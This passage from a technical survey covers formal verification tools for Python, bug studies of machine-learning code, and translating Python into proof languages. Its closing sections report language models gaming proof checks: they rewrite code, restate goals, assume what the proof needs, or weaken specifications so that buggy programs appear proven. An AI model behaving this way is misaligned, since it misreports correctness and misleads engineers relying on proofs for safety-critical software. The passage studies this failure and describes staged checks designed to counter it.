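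An unsupported construct does little harm if it stops the tool with an error, because the engineer knows that nothing has been proved. Other gaps are harder to notice. In one documented case, two threads that add 1 to a shared counter can lose an update, but ESBMC reports that verification succeeded, even though it finds the fault in the equivalent C program. The developers attribute the difference to the points at which the Python version allows a switch between threads.

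NumPy support is weaker still. ESBMC represents an array as an ordinary Python list, without its shape or the number of bits in each element, so it can't check whether two images have compatible dimensions or detect when an 8-bit pixel overflows. Some functions, including NumPy's sine and square root, return a fixed placeholder regardless of input. ESBMC warns that these are unsuitable for numerical verification. An assertion about a square root could pass or fail because of the placeholder alone.

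Farias and colleagues named AI libraries as a goal in 2024. Two years later, ESBMC could check some of the control logic around a network if that logic used plain numbers, but it could not check a typical script that prepares images for training. One advantage over Nagini for checking such control logic is that ESBMC's solvers can represent floating-point numbers exactly, including "not a number". A bounded check of `clamp` can therefore find the case that a proof over real numbers misses.

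### Symbolic execution with CrossHair

CrossHair, an open-source tool begun by Phillip Schanely, leaves the program in Python and runs it in CPython. The programmer can write a contract in the text that documents a function:

```python
def limit(want: int, top: int) -> int:
    """
    pre: top >= 0
    post: 0 <= __return__ <= top
    """
```

CrossHair then calls the function with special objects in place of `want` and `top`. This is symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns, one path at a time. When the loop compares `speed` with `want`, Python calls the special object's comparison method, as it would for any class that defines one. The method returns a formula instead of true or false. The `while` statement needs true or false, so CrossHair uses an SMT solver to find which are possible, picks one and records it as a condition of the current path.

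On one path `want` is 0 or less, so the function returns 0. On another, `want` is 1 and `top` is at least 1, so it returns 1. At the end of each path, CrossHair uses the solver to check whether any inputs that follow that path break the postcondition. With the `<=` mistake, it would soon find that the function returns 1 when `top` is 0 and `want` is 1, and it would print that call as a counterexample.

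Operator methods make `a + b` hard to analyse from source code, but they also make this technique possible. CrossHair doesn't need a separate model of method lookup, because the interpreter performs it. But `limit` has a separate path for each number of passes through its loop, so there is no limit to the number of paths, and CrossHair stops when its time runs out. If it has found no counterexample by then, the contract holds on the paths it tried, but a fault that appears only after a million passes may remain. An integer version of `clamp` has no loops and only three paths. If CrossHair completes them all, the result is much closer to a proof.

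Native extensions limit CrossHair's search. Compiled code needs an actual number, so when an unknown value reaches a library such as NumPy, CrossHair must choose a number and check the rest of that path for that number only. CrossHair also runs the code it checks, so it is unsafe to use on a function that deletes files or commands a motor.

### Strata and the tagged "any" type

Strata is a framework for building verifiers in the proof assistant Lean. *PastaLean* credits it to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Strata compiles Python into Laurel, an intermediate language also intended for Java and JavaScript, and then compiles Laurel into conditions for an SMT solver.

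Strata's front end doesn't have to infer a single type for each variable, because it puts every value in a box with a tag that records its type. The number 42 becomes `from_int(42)`. The line `speed = speed + 1` becomes roughly this:

```text
assert isfrom_int(speed)
speed := from_int(as_int(speed) + 1)
```

The solver must prove the `assert`. If `speed` might hold text, the proof fails at that line, so the type fault appears like any other broken specification. Similarly, a special variable records whether an exception has occurred, and later statements run only if none has.

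Boxing fits Python's behaviour better than ESBMC's single inferred types, but it gives the solver more to prove. A proof about the loop in `limit` must show that `speed` is still an integer on each pass, as well as that it stays in range. One reviewer of the documentation asked whether Strata removes any boxes before calling the solver, since leaving them all in could produce formulas that are hard to solve.

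*Document the Python front-end*, an addition to the project proposed by the GitHub contributor tautschnig in May 2026, describes the target as procedural code that calls library functions with known specifications. Its example is boto3, the Python library for AWS's cloud services. The verifier assumes these specifications are correct, as Nagini does with its stub files. If a function has no specification, Strata treats its result as an unknown value. That doesn't matter when a program passes an unknown integer to `limit` as `want`, because any integer is safe there. In other programs, the solver usually can't prove or refute a condition, and Strata reports it as inconclusive.

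The same reviewer doubted that this treatment of unknown functions is always sound. If Strata models a call as a mathematical function of its arguments, repeated calls with the same arguments must give the same result, but a call that reads a sensor may give a different result each time. However, Strata's *The Laurel Language* describes a second kind of unknown in Laurel without that restriction.

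The developers themselves call one gap unsound:

```python
a = [1, 2, 3]
c = a
a.append(4)
```

In Python, `a` and `c` are two names for one list, so `c` also contains the 4. In Strata's model, the second line makes a copy, so `c` still has three items, and the solver could prove that `len(c)` is 3, which is false. Nagini's permissions exist largely to handle such sharing. Strata's *Debugging the Python front-end*, a guide in the same proposal, tells contributors not to patch the problem locally because the fix requires changing the memory model. The guide also lists unsupported features, such as storing a nested function in a variable.

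Strata was still unfinished in 2026. In April, Laurel's manual marked exceptions and model checking as work in progress, and in October Strata's README still warned of breaking changes. An engineer could use Strata to find faults in scripts, but a clean result would not be proof for a safety case.

### What each tool requires and guarantees

| Tool | What the programmer writes | How the tool handles types | Meaning of a clean result |
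|---|---|---|---|
| Nagini | Annotations, contracts and loop invariants | Rejects programs that fail Mypy | The contracts hold for all inputs, if the library contracts are right |
| ESBMC-Python | Assertions and unknown inputs | Infers missing types | No violation up to the bound, or at all if k-induction succeeds, within the modelled features |
| CrossHair | Annotations and contracts | Lets CPython resolve them | No violation on the paths explored |
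| Strata | Assertions and library specifications | Tags every value | The conditions hold in a model that ignores shared lists |

Nagini offers the strongest guarantee but requires the most work. `limit` has three lines of contract for five lines of code. A team could write contracts at that rate for a few hundred lines of braking logic, but could hardly do so for a training pipeline that changes every week. CrossHair and ESBMC-Python require less work and are better suited to finding faults than to ruling them out.

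All the published Python examples are small. Nagini's main example from working software was a single class, and ESBMC-Python checked Ethereum's functions one at a time. Strata's developers keep annotated benchmark programs with expected results, mainly to notice when a change breaks something. Mopsa analysed longer programs as a whole, but it checked a simpler property. Program length matters less for Nagini because it checks each function separately. Its limit is the number of functions and libraries for which somebody has written a correct contract.

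Most of these results come from the tools' own developers, who also chose the test programs. ESBMC has a long record in SV-COMP, where other people choose the programs and the organisers check the answers, but those results are for its C engine, not its Python front end. The 2026 survey acknowledges this problem. ESBMC's lead developer co-wrote the survey, and about a quarter of its sources come from the ESBMC team. An independent comparison of these four tools on the same Python code would be more informative than more examples from any one of them.

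Researchers who build newer tools still consider the problem unsolved. *PyVeritas* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes Python as lacking robust tools for formal verification and proposes using a language model to translate it into C. *VeriPy* (2026) lists the work of preparing code and the limited coverage of Python's semantics among the barriers to wider use of its verifier.

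## Bugs in machine-learning programs and the analysers built for them

Mopsa and the solver-based tools handle libraries such as NumPy badly or not at all, so some researchers have built narrower analysers, each for one kind of fault in machine-learning code. Their usefulness depends on which faults programmers make, and several research groups have counted these faults.

### Which faults programmers make

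Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, collected 175 bugs from programs that use TensorFlow. They took 87 from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, and 88 from corrections to projects on GitHub. They sorted the bugs by cause:

| Cause | Bugs | Could a general type or exception analysis catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new TensorFlow version changed a function | 44 | Often |
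| Unsuitable model settings or structure | 38 | Rarely |
| Misuse of a TensorFlow function | 33 | Sometimes |
| Arrays with mismatched dimensions | 24 | Only if it tracks dimensions |
| Confusion about how TensorFlow runs a program | 17 | Rarely |
| Inefficient structure | 3 | No |
| Other, such as undefined variables | 16 | Sometimes |

The right-hand column is inferred from the study's bug descriptions, since the study did not test any analysers. The bugs in the first row usually arose because TensorFlow's developers had renamed a function or reordered its arguments. A type checker can flag a call to a function that no longer exists. But some of these bugs date from the upgrade to TensorFlow 1.0, and 40 of the 88 GitHub bugs came from a single project, so this cause may be less common today. In the fifth row, one programmer wrote three assignments and expected them to run in order, but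 TensorFlow could run them in any order. A type checker would miss this bug because all the types were correct.

In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) examined 415 bugs from Stack Overflow and 555 from GitHub across five libraries. They attributed some bugs to missing type checks and linked this to Python's dynamic typing. These bugs made up 15% of the Stack Overflow sample for TensorFlow, 8% for Keras and 30% for Theano, though the Theano figure represents only about eight bugs. Across all five libraries, they made up roughly one bug in eight, close to the one in seven that Khan and colleagues found Mypy could catch in Python projects generally.

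The most common bugs on Stack Overflow involved badly formatted or uncleaned data, which accounted for 26%. In one program, an image had brightness values between 0 and 1, and the programmer converted them to whole numbers. Every value below 1 became 0, so the image turned black. Python raised no exception, and a type checker would not have reported an error.

For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow and interviewed 20 developers. Arrays with the wrong dimensions accounted for at least 43 of the 149 faults from code and forum posts, but only a handful of the 226 from interviews. The interviewees talked much more about missing preprocessing, too little training data and wrong labels. Programmers can't usually solve problems like these by asking a question on Stack Overflow, so counts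 based on forum posts understate them.

All these counts also give little information about ordinary programming errors, such as a wrong loop condition, which Humbatova and colleagues deliberately left out. Of the 100 randomly chosen bug reports and fixes they checked from deep-learning projects, 97 were unrelated to the deep-learning library. There may therefore be more bugs for a general analyser to find in such projects than the studies suggest.

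In *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?*, Wang, Meijer and colleagues (2024) classified 746 of 92,542 crashes in notebooks, which are documents made of separate code cells that a user can run in any order. The most common type, at 17.8%, was the use of an undefined variable. A linter catches many such errors in an ordinary script. In these notebooks, though, they usually occurred because someone had run the cells out of order or continued after an earlier cell had failed, so a tool that reads the cells from top to bottom might find nothing wrong.

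The samples differ a good deal in how often they contain dimension errors:

| Sample | Dimension errors | Bugs that stop the program |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow programs (2018) | 14% | 64% |
| Five libraries, Stack Overflow only (2019) | 13% | 66% |
| Three libraries, code and forum posts (2019) | 29% | Not counted |
| Interviews with developers (2019) | 3% | Not counted |
| Notebook crashes (2024) | 7% | All, by selection |

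Programmers probably fix many dimension errors before they share their code, because these errors stop the program. In Islam and colleagues' TensorFlow data, dimension errors caused 16% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and none of those on GitHub. Islam and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the causes of bugs followed similar patterns on both sites. Their statistical test compared only five libraries, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

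More recent studies cover other software and do not update these percentages. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) lists 34 symptoms and 28 causes of bugs in frameworks that spread training over many processors. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) sorts problem reports about large language models into ten categories, with subtypes for parallelism and numerical precision.

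### Two errors in tensor shapes

A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, and its shape is the list of their sizes. For example, a batch of 64 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels has the shape (64, 28, 28). This script takes 1,000 such images in batches of 64 and turns each image into a row of 784 numbers:

```python
for start in range(0, 1000, 64):
    batch = images[start:start + 64]
    rows = batch.reshape(64, 784)
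    train(rows)
```

The first 15 batches use 960 images, which leaves 40 for the last one. Those 40 images contain 31,360 numbers, too few to fill 64 rows of 784, so Python raises an exception. A test on the first few hundred images would not reveal the error.

A programmer might try to fix this by writing `reshape(64, -1)`, which makes NumPy calculate the row length. Because 31,360 is divisible by 64, NumPy returns 64 rows of 490 numbers, and some rows mix pixels from two images. The program fails later, at the network's first layer, which takes rows of 784 numbers, and the error message points to the wrong line. The correct version is `reshape(-1, 784)`, which sets the row length to 784 and lets the number of rows vary.

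The second error raises no exception. Suppose a network estimates the distance to pedestrians and returns its predictions as a column of shape (32, 1), but the correct distances are in an array of shape (32,). When a program subtracts the correct distances from the predictions, NumPy applies a rule called broadcasting, which lines up the two shapes from the right, treats a missing dimension as 1, and stretches any dimension of size 1 to match the other array. Here both arrays stretch, and the result is a 32 by 32 table of every prediction minus every correct distance. Only the 32 entries on the diagonal compare a prediction with its own correct answer.

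During training, the program adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Three pedestrians are enough to show the damage:

```python
predicted = np.array([[10.0], [20.0], [60.0]])
actual = np.array([10.0, 20.0, 60.0])
loss = ((predicted - actual) ** 2).mean()
```

The predictions are perfect, so the loss should be 0, but it is about 933. If the network predicted 30 metres, the average, for all three pedestrians, the loss would fall to about 467. A little algebra explains why. With `p` for the predictions and `y` for the correct distances, the program computes:

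```text
mean of (p[i] - y[j])² over all pairs i, j
  = mean of (p[i] - mean of y)² + variance of y
```

The network can't change the variance, so it can reduce the loss only by moving every prediction towards the average. After training, it therefore reports much the same distance for a pedestrian 10 metres away as for one 60 metres away. Developers would soon notice such a crude failure in a network with a single output, but it is harder to spot when the loss has several parts and only one is wrong.

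### How shape analysers work

Ordinary type checking usually misses both errors, because arrays of every shape have the same Python type. A shape analyser replaces each array with its shape, and each library function with a rule about shapes. For matrix multiplication, the rule is that shapes (a, b) and (c, d) fit only if b equals c, and the result then has shape (a, d). Here is the rule applied to two layers of a network:

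```python
hidden = rows @ w1     # w1 has shape (784, 128)
output = hidden @ w2   # w2 has shape (64, 10)
```

1. The analyser gives `rows` the shape (n, 784), where n is the unknown number of images.
2. In the first multiplication 784 equals 784, so `hidden` has the shape (n, 128).
3. The second multiplication needs 128 to equal 64, which is false for every n. The analyser reports an error before anyone has loaded an image.

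In the batch example, `reshape(64, 784)` requires n × 784 to equal 64 × 784. An analyser that assumes every batch is full will miss the error. If it allows any n from 1 to 64, a solver will find a value that breaks the rule, such as 40. However, if the data set has 1,024 images, it divides exactly into 16 full batches and the report is a false alarm. The size of a data set is often recorded only in a file, so an engineer has to supply it or accept reports that may be false.

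Ariadne (2018) and Pythia (2020) are static analysers for tensor shapes in TensorFlow programs, and PyTea (2022) does similar work for PyTorch. Someone has to write and maintain a shape rule for each function, as with Mopsa's library stubs. Another tool, ShapeTracer, resulted from a study of 12,289 failed TensorFlow jobs, according to *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023).

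*ShapeFlow* (2020) looks for the same errors dynamically and aims to find them much faster than TensorFlow would. Its developers tested it on programs from the bug collections of Zhang and colleagues and of Islam and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, the programs from Stack Overflow averaged 42 lines, while the six from GitHub averaged 1,304. Results on the shorter programs are weak evidence of how well a tool would work on a full training pipeline.

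Checking for illegal operations won't catch the bug in the distance example, because the subtraction is legal. An analyser could warn whenever both arrays stretch, but programmers sometimes do this on purpose, for instance to compare every point in one set with every point in another. A better solution is for the programmer to state that both arrays must have the same shape. Since version 3.11, Python's type annotations have been able to name an array's dimensions, which is enough to express this requirement. The notation introduced in 3.11 can't express arithmetic, so it can't state that flattening a 28 by 28 image gives 784 numbers.

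Migeed and colleagues (2024) applied gradual typing to shapes, so a programmer can specify some dimensions and leave others unknown. This makes it easier to start adding shape annotations to existing code, but, as with `Any`, mistakes can pass unnoticed wherever a dimension is unknown.

Some mismatches depend on data that no analyser can find in the source code. In one notebook, a network had five outputs, but the images it was about to train on belonged to only two classes. In *CRANE-LLM*, Wang, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) gave language models the code together with facts from the running notebook, such as array shapes and the number of classes, and asked whether the next cell would crash. They tested the models on 111 notebooks that crashed and a repaired version of each. The extra facts raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points across three models, all now well behind the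 best available. A prediction like this can prevent hours of wasted training, but it doesn't prove that the cell is safe to run.

They also describe how a crash in a notebook can leave a silent fault. In their example, a cell updates the network's weights and then crashes because of a shape mismatch in the validation step. The programmer corrects the mismatch and reruns the cell, which updates the weights a second time. Python reports no error, even though the network no longer matches the code.

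### Infinite and undefined numbers

Zhang and colleagues describe a TensorFlow tutorial program that ran well on its original data but crashed on another data set after about 8,000 rounds of training. The fault was in the loss, which was essentially this:

```python
loss = -sum(actual * log(predicted))
```

For each possible answer, `actual` is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, while `predicted` is the probability that the network assigns to it. As the network becomes more certain, the probability it assigns to a wrong answer can become so small that the computer rounds it to 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and 0 times minus infinity is "not a number". This value can spread through later calculations into the network's weights.

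Testing is unreliable for a fault like this. Training is partly random, so the crash might come at round 7,900 in one run and at round 8,100 in the next, and a test that stopped at round 8,000 would catch only the first. TensorFlow's error message also pointed to the wrong line.

Interval analysis finds the fault without running any training. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its logarithm lies between minus infinity and 0, and the analyser reports that the result may be infinite. The recommended repair was to add 10⁻⁹ to the probability. The logarithm then can't fall below about −20.7, so the analyser can prove the line safe.

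DEBAR, a static analyser from 2020, looks for numerical faults of this kind. It analyses the graph of operations that a TensorFlow program builds, not the Python code itself, which spares it most of the difficulties with dynamic typing. It still has to deal with false alarms from intervals. For example, programmers often subtract the largest value in an array before they take exponentials, to keep the results from overflowing:

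```python
e = exp(x - max(x))
```

No element of `x` is greater than `max(x)`, so `x - max(x)` is never positive and its exponential is never more than 1. But if an analyser records only that the values lie between −1,000 and 1,000, and treats `x` and `max(x)` as unrelated, it will calculate that the difference could be 2,000 and report an overflow, because the exponential of 2,000 is too large for a floating-point number. To avoid this false alarm, it must track the relation between `x` and `max(x)`, as polyhedra do for ordinary variables.

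### Test data that leaks into training

Developers set aside part of their data as test data, so that they can estimate how well a model will do on examples it has never seen. If information from the test data influences training, which is known as data leakage, the estimate is too optimistic. Burk (2023), in *A Dynamic Analysis-Based Linter for Python*, gives an example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Slightly shortened, it is:

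```python
chosen = SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(X, y)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(chosen, y)
model.fit(X_train, y_train)
accuracy_score(y_test, model.predict(X_test))
```

The data are 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers, and each row has a random label, 0 or 1. Nobody can predict random labels, so the accuracy should be about 50%, but the program reports 76%. Some of the 10,000 columns match the labels by chance, and the first line keeps the 25 that match best across all 200 rows, including the rows that later become test data.

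The program has no type errors and raises no exceptions. To find the leak, an analyser can track which rows of the original data each value depends on:

1. At first, each row of `X` depends only on itself.
2. The selection uses every row to choose the columns, so each row of `chosen` now depends on all of them.
3. After the split, `X_train` therefore depends on rows that belong to the test data.
4. The program trains a model on `X_train` and measures it on `X_test`, so the analyser reports a leak.

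If the program split the data first and chose the columns from the training rows alone, the analyser would report nothing.

Yang and colleagues (2022) built a static analyser for data leaks in scikit-learn programs. According to Burk, it represents the program as logical facts, applies rules to those facts to find leaks, and uses heuristics to compensate for inaccuracies. Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban instead based their analysis on abstract interpretation, which can in principle guarantee that the analysis reports every leak of the kind it models.

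Leakage matters for safety because it corrupts the evidence that developers use to decide whether a model is good enough, although it does not directly change how a car behaves. Code analysis can't detect every leak. If a camera records 30 images a second and a script assigns them at random to training and test data, nearly identical images will end up in both. None of these analysers would flag the code, because nothing in it shows that neighbouring images are alike.

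### Machine-learning rules on Kaggle programs

Burk's own tool, built at the University of Stuttgart, checks programs while they run. Among its rules are ten specific to machine learning. Burk applied it to 554 programs from three competitions on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, with a limit of 30 minutes for each program, and then inspected 34 of the findings by hand:

| Rule | Programs that broke it | Findings inspected | High risk | False positives |
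|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data prepared differently | 23 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak during data preparation | 17 and 2, under two rules | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Extremely large training updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison with "not a number" | 27 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Infinite or undefined numbers | 123 as inputs, 153 as outputs | 25 | 0 | 17 |

All three leaks that Burk inspected were serious. The leak rules recognised only a few library functions, so they probably missed other leaks. Most of the findings about infinite and undefined numbers were harmless, because the programs removed these values before training. The table counts these findings as false positives, even though the values did occur.

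Burk reports that 49.8% of the programs produced or used infinite or undefined numbers. This figure comes from adding the 123 programs that broke one rule to the 153 that broke the other. A program that broke both would be counted twice, so the true share could be as low as 28%.

Like any tool that observes a run, Burk's can't rule out faults on paths the run didn't take. It also made programs up to seven times slower. That may be acceptable for a short trial before training, but rarely for a training run that takes weeks.

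### Dangerous models from correct programs

A training program can pass all these checks and still produce a dangerous network, for instance if none of its training images show pedestrians at night. Humbatova and colleagues asked 21 other developers about the faults they had met. Problems with training data were the most widespread, and 61% of those who had met them called them critical. Of those who had met wrong tensor shapes, 21% called them critical, and nobody said they took a lot of effort to fix. The survey is small, but it suggests that shape analysers deal with some of the easier problems.

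Other causes of bugs also lie partly outside the program. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) compares 2,365 bugs from deep-learning systems with 2,913 from other software. Many of the deep-learning bugs were connected to training data, graphics processors or external libraries, which may explain why existing techniques for locating bugs did poorly on them. A correct script can also fail because of a bug in a library it uses. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) presents PHOENIX, a tool that uses a language model to search for tensor bugs inside deep-learning frameworks, guided in part by 40 past fixes to PyTorch.

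Better analysis could add most to testing by catching silent faults in the code. Zhang and colleagues found some bugs that only code review had exposed, in programs whose networks still reached good accuracy. They explain that each number in a large array contributes little to the final answer, so a mistake often has no visible effect but can still change the answer for certain inputs.

An analyser needs information about what the programmer intended to catch such a fault. In one project, a script loaded a network's trained weights and then called a function that replaced them with random numbers. Both calls were valid but in the wrong order. A rule against initialising weights after loading them would catch this. One of Humbatova and colleagues' interviewees had loaded images with the colour channels as the first dimension instead of the last, and the program ran anyway. Shape annotations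 could reveal that mistake because the dimensions have different sizes, but they would miss swapped red and blue channels, which leave the shape unchanged.

Shape analysis affects safety more directly in the code that runs in the vehicle. A crash during training wastes time but usually happens long before anyone relies on the model. In a car with six cameras, however, the same hard-coded `reshape` might expect six images each time. If one camera fails, only five arrive, and the program stops while the car is moving. An analyser that treats the number of images as unknown can find this error before the car leaves the factory.

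## Translating Python into languages that have proof tools

Lean, Dafny and C already have tools that can check a much wider range of properties than a shape analyser, which looks for one kind of fault. A team could translate its Python program into one of these languages and verify the translation. Nagini and Strata also translate Python, but into intermediate languages built for solvers rather than languages in which people write programs by hand.

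A proof about the translation applies to the Python program only if the two behave alike. In the faulty `limit` function, `speed <= top` lets a car exceed its maximum speed by 1. If the translator writes `speed < top` instead, Dafny will prove that the speed stays in range, but the car running the Python will still go too fast. A translation that adds a fault to a correct program does less harm because the proof usually fails and somebody looks into it.

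A translation can look the same as the original Python and raise no type error, yet compute a different result. For example, Python rounds `7 // -2` down to −4, whereas ordinary integer division in both C and Lean gives −3.

### Translation by fixed rules

PastaLean, from October 2026, translates Python into Lean by fixed rules. Its developers explain in *PastaLean* that a language model might translate an incorrect Python program into a correct Lean one. A fixed rule translates `<=` the same way whether or not the programmer meant to write it. The translation has four steps:

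1. Python's own parser turns the file into a syntax tree.
2. A type-inference program works out a type for each variable, because Lean needs one. If a value has no single type, PastaLean puts it in a tagged box, much as Strata does.
3. A rule for each kind of statement or expression produces the corresponding Lean code. For division, the rule uses a special operator that rounds as Python does.
4. If the programmer has written a contract, PastaLean turns it into a theorem, which somebody still has to prove.

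Programmers write the contracts in the Python file, using nearly the same words as in Nagini, so engineers don't have to learn Lean to check that a contract states what they meant.

PastaLean produces two Lean versions of each function. The version for proofs uses exact numbers and simple linked lists, for which Lean's mathematical library already has many theorems. The version for running uses floating-point numbers and arrays, which are faster. PastaLean's developers ran this second version on three collections of short programming exercises and compared its results with CPython's:

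| Collection | Programs translated | Tests with the same result as CPython |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 151 of 164 (92.1%) | 7,007 of 7,007 (100%) |
| LeetCode | 2,391 of 2,589 (92.4%) | 208,736 of 215,126 (97.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 469 of 476 (98.5%) | 10,213 of 10,213 (100%) |

A program counts as translated if Lean accepts the types in the result. One of the 13 HumanEval+ programs that failed returns a list of words for some inputs and a number for others, so no single Lean type fits. All 13 worked once the developers added a type hint.

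The test results cover only translated programs and leave out any test that involves `None`, a dictionary or an object. Leaving out `None` matters because it caused the largest group of bugs that Khan and colleagues caught with Mypy.

Proof is much less advanced than translation. PastaLean's automatic search proved 8 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and a person or a language model has to prove the rest. The developers published five examples that language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and a person reviewed. In one, the contract for a function that lists the prime numbers below `n` requires that every item be between 2 and `n - 1` and that the list have at most `n` items. A function that always returned an empty list would meet this contract, so the proof doesn't show that the function finds primes.

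### Where the translation differs from Python

The version used for proofs replaces floating-point numbers with exact rational or real numbers, so a proof can miss rounding errors and "not a number" values, as with Nagini's option for real numbers. The version that runs uses floating-point numbers. The developers rely on tests to check that the two versions agree, but nobody has proved it.

Another difference concerns aliasing, where two names refer to the same object. This program, adapted from the developers' example, counts camera faults:

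```python
class Faults:
    def __init__(self): self.count = 0
    def add(self): self.count = self.count + 1

def demo():
    a = Faults()
    b = a
    b.add()
    b.add()
    return a.count
```

By default, PastaLean treats an object as a plain record and copies it on assignment, as Strata does with lists:

| Code | In Python | In the default translation |
|---|---|---|
| `a = Faults()` | One object with a count of 0 | One record with a count of 0 |
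| `b = a` | A second name for that object | A separate copy |
| `b.add()`, twice | The object's count is 2 | The copy's count is 2, but `a` still has 0 |
| `return a.count` | 2 | 0 |

An engineer could therefore prove that `demo` always returns 0, which is true of the Lean program but false of the Python one. With the option `--heap`, PastaLean stores each object at an address. The line `b = a` then copies the address, and `demo` returns 2. The option is off by default because it makes proofs harder, since the programmer must keep track of which addresses a function may change.

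Machine-learning programs depend heavily on aliasing. In PyTorch, the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, refers to the same weights as the network. If a translator gave the optimiser a copy instead, the optimiser would adjust only that copy and the network would learn nothing.

PastaLean also uses a variable's declared type to select which method to call. Suppose a program has a class `Camera` and a subclass `NightCamera`, which replaces the method `exposure` with its own version. If a list declared to hold `Camera` objects contains a `NightCamera`, Python calls the night version, but the translated program calls the ordinary one. PastaLean has no option to correct this. Its developers say that the short scripts they aim at rarely need methods to be selected by an object's actual class. PyTorch programs do, because each type of network layer replaces the `forward` method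 of a common parent class.

PastaLean supports only the library functions that someone has rewritten in Lean, including some from NumPy and SciPy. If a line uses any other library function, PastaLean replaces the line with a placeholder and shows a warning. This is harmless when the line only writes to a log. But if the line is `brake.apply()`, the translated program never brakes, and the engineer has to notice the warning to catch the omission.

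The rocq-of-python project from Formal Land also uses a fixed translator, but it represents Python's behaviour explicitly in Rocq, whereas PastaLean maps Python's types to Lean's own. This could make it easier to match Python's behaviour, but it could also make proofs longer, because theorems about ordinary numbers and lists don't apply directly. The project is on hold, so there is little evidence for either effect.

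### Translation by language models

A language model can translate code for which nobody has written a translation rule. PastaLean's developers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to translate the same exercises into Lean, five times each. On HumanEval, 75.4% of its translations compiled and passed every test, and on LiveCodeBench 52.5% did. Most failures were easy to detect because Lean rejected the code. Among translations that compiled, at least 98% of the tests gave the same result as CPython.

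These figures don't measure how often a model repairs a bug by accident, because the exercises came with correct solutions. A model that silently corrected every mistake would have scored just as well.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's PyVeritas uses a language model to translate a Python program into C, then runs a bounded model checker on the translation. C has mature checkers, but its fixed-size integers can lead them to report overflows that would not occur in Python. ESBMC can produce false reports for the same reason.

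In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) translated Python into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verification platform. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model, added types to the Python code and wrote a WhyML version with a contract. Why3 then tried to prove that version correct. If the proof failed, the model received the error messages and its previous attempts, and tried again up to ten times.

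The model produced a provable program for nine of ten small functions, failing only on bubble sort, a simple sorting method. Functions with a plain `if` took 1.5 attempts on average, and those with `while` loops took 5.5. About half of the errors came from misuse of Why3, such as using a library that did not exist.

This loop accepts any change that makes the proof succeed, and no step compares the WhyML with the Python. In the binary search function, the model had trouble with Python's floating-point numbers, tried real numbers, and then switched to integers, which Why3 accepted. For a function that sums a list, it stopped trying to use a loop and wrote a recursive function instead. Danial and Khan also found that the model used the simplest specification when it could not prove a complex one. The proofs therefore establish less about the original Python than a reader would expect from nine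 successes out of ten.

### Freezing the translation before the proof

In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) took 103 correct Python functions from HumanEval and paired each with a buggy version that broke the same specification. He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, to write a Dafny version of each function that met the specification, with no restrictions on method. The model produced proofs for 98% of the correct functions and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the false proofs it rewrote the code, in 35% it restated the goal with helper functions of its own, and in the remaining 8% it assumed what the proof needed.

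Lahiri's method restricts what the model can see and change at each stage:

1. The model defines the library functions that the program uses and writes down any conditions on its inputs, working from the documentation. The system freezes both before the model sees the specification.
2. The model translates the program into Dafny. It has to tag every line, either with the Python line it came from or as an addition with no counterpart. The system rejects untagged lines. The model receives only syntax and type errors at this stage, so it can't adjust the code to suit the proof.
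3. The model translates the specification, and the system freezes that too.
4. The model adds loop invariants and other proof steps until Dafny accepts the program. After every attempt, the system checks that the frozen parts are unchanged.

A failed proof doesn't show that a program is wrong, because the model may simply have missed the right invariant. To refute a program, the model therefore proposes an input and proves that the program breaks its specification on that input. Lahiri also tried a version that translates Python into C and searches for such inputs with CBMC, a bounded model checker. As a further comparison, he asked the model for its opinion without any proof:

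| Method | Correct programs accepted, of 103 | Buggy programs accepted, of 103 | Buggy programs refuted | Correct programs refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, with Dafny | 72 | 5 | 47 | 6 |
| Staged, with CBMC | Not attempted | Not attempted | 65 | 7 |
| Unrestricted proof | About 101 | About 101 | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Opinion only | 47 | 2 | 101 | 56 |

When Lahiri combined refutation and proof in Dafny, the system gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs and was right on 118, which is 92% of its verdicts and 57% of all the programs.

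Four of the five buggy programs that it accepted show where faithfulness still fails. One was supposed to return the largest number in a list but added 1 to it. The specification required the result to equal Python's `max`, so the model had to define `max` in Dafny. It copied the program's own loop, including the extra 1, and Dafny correctly proved that the two matched. In two other cases, the model declared a list of numbers as a list of integers, which excluded the fractional inputs on which the program failed. A fourth proof relied on too strict a condition on the input text. Accepting the fifth program was correct, because it failed only on inputs that its description ruled out.

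In each of the six false refutations, the input broke the specification, but the program's author had probably never meant to allow such inputs. One example was a negative modulus.

The opinion-only method accepted two buggy programs, and the staged method accepted five. With numbers this small, the difference means little, and the opinion-only method also rejected more than half of the correct programs. But the result suggests that the main benefit of the staged proofs is that an engineer can check them, which is not possible with an opinion alone. For example, someone who read the Dafny definition of `max` could notice the extra 1.

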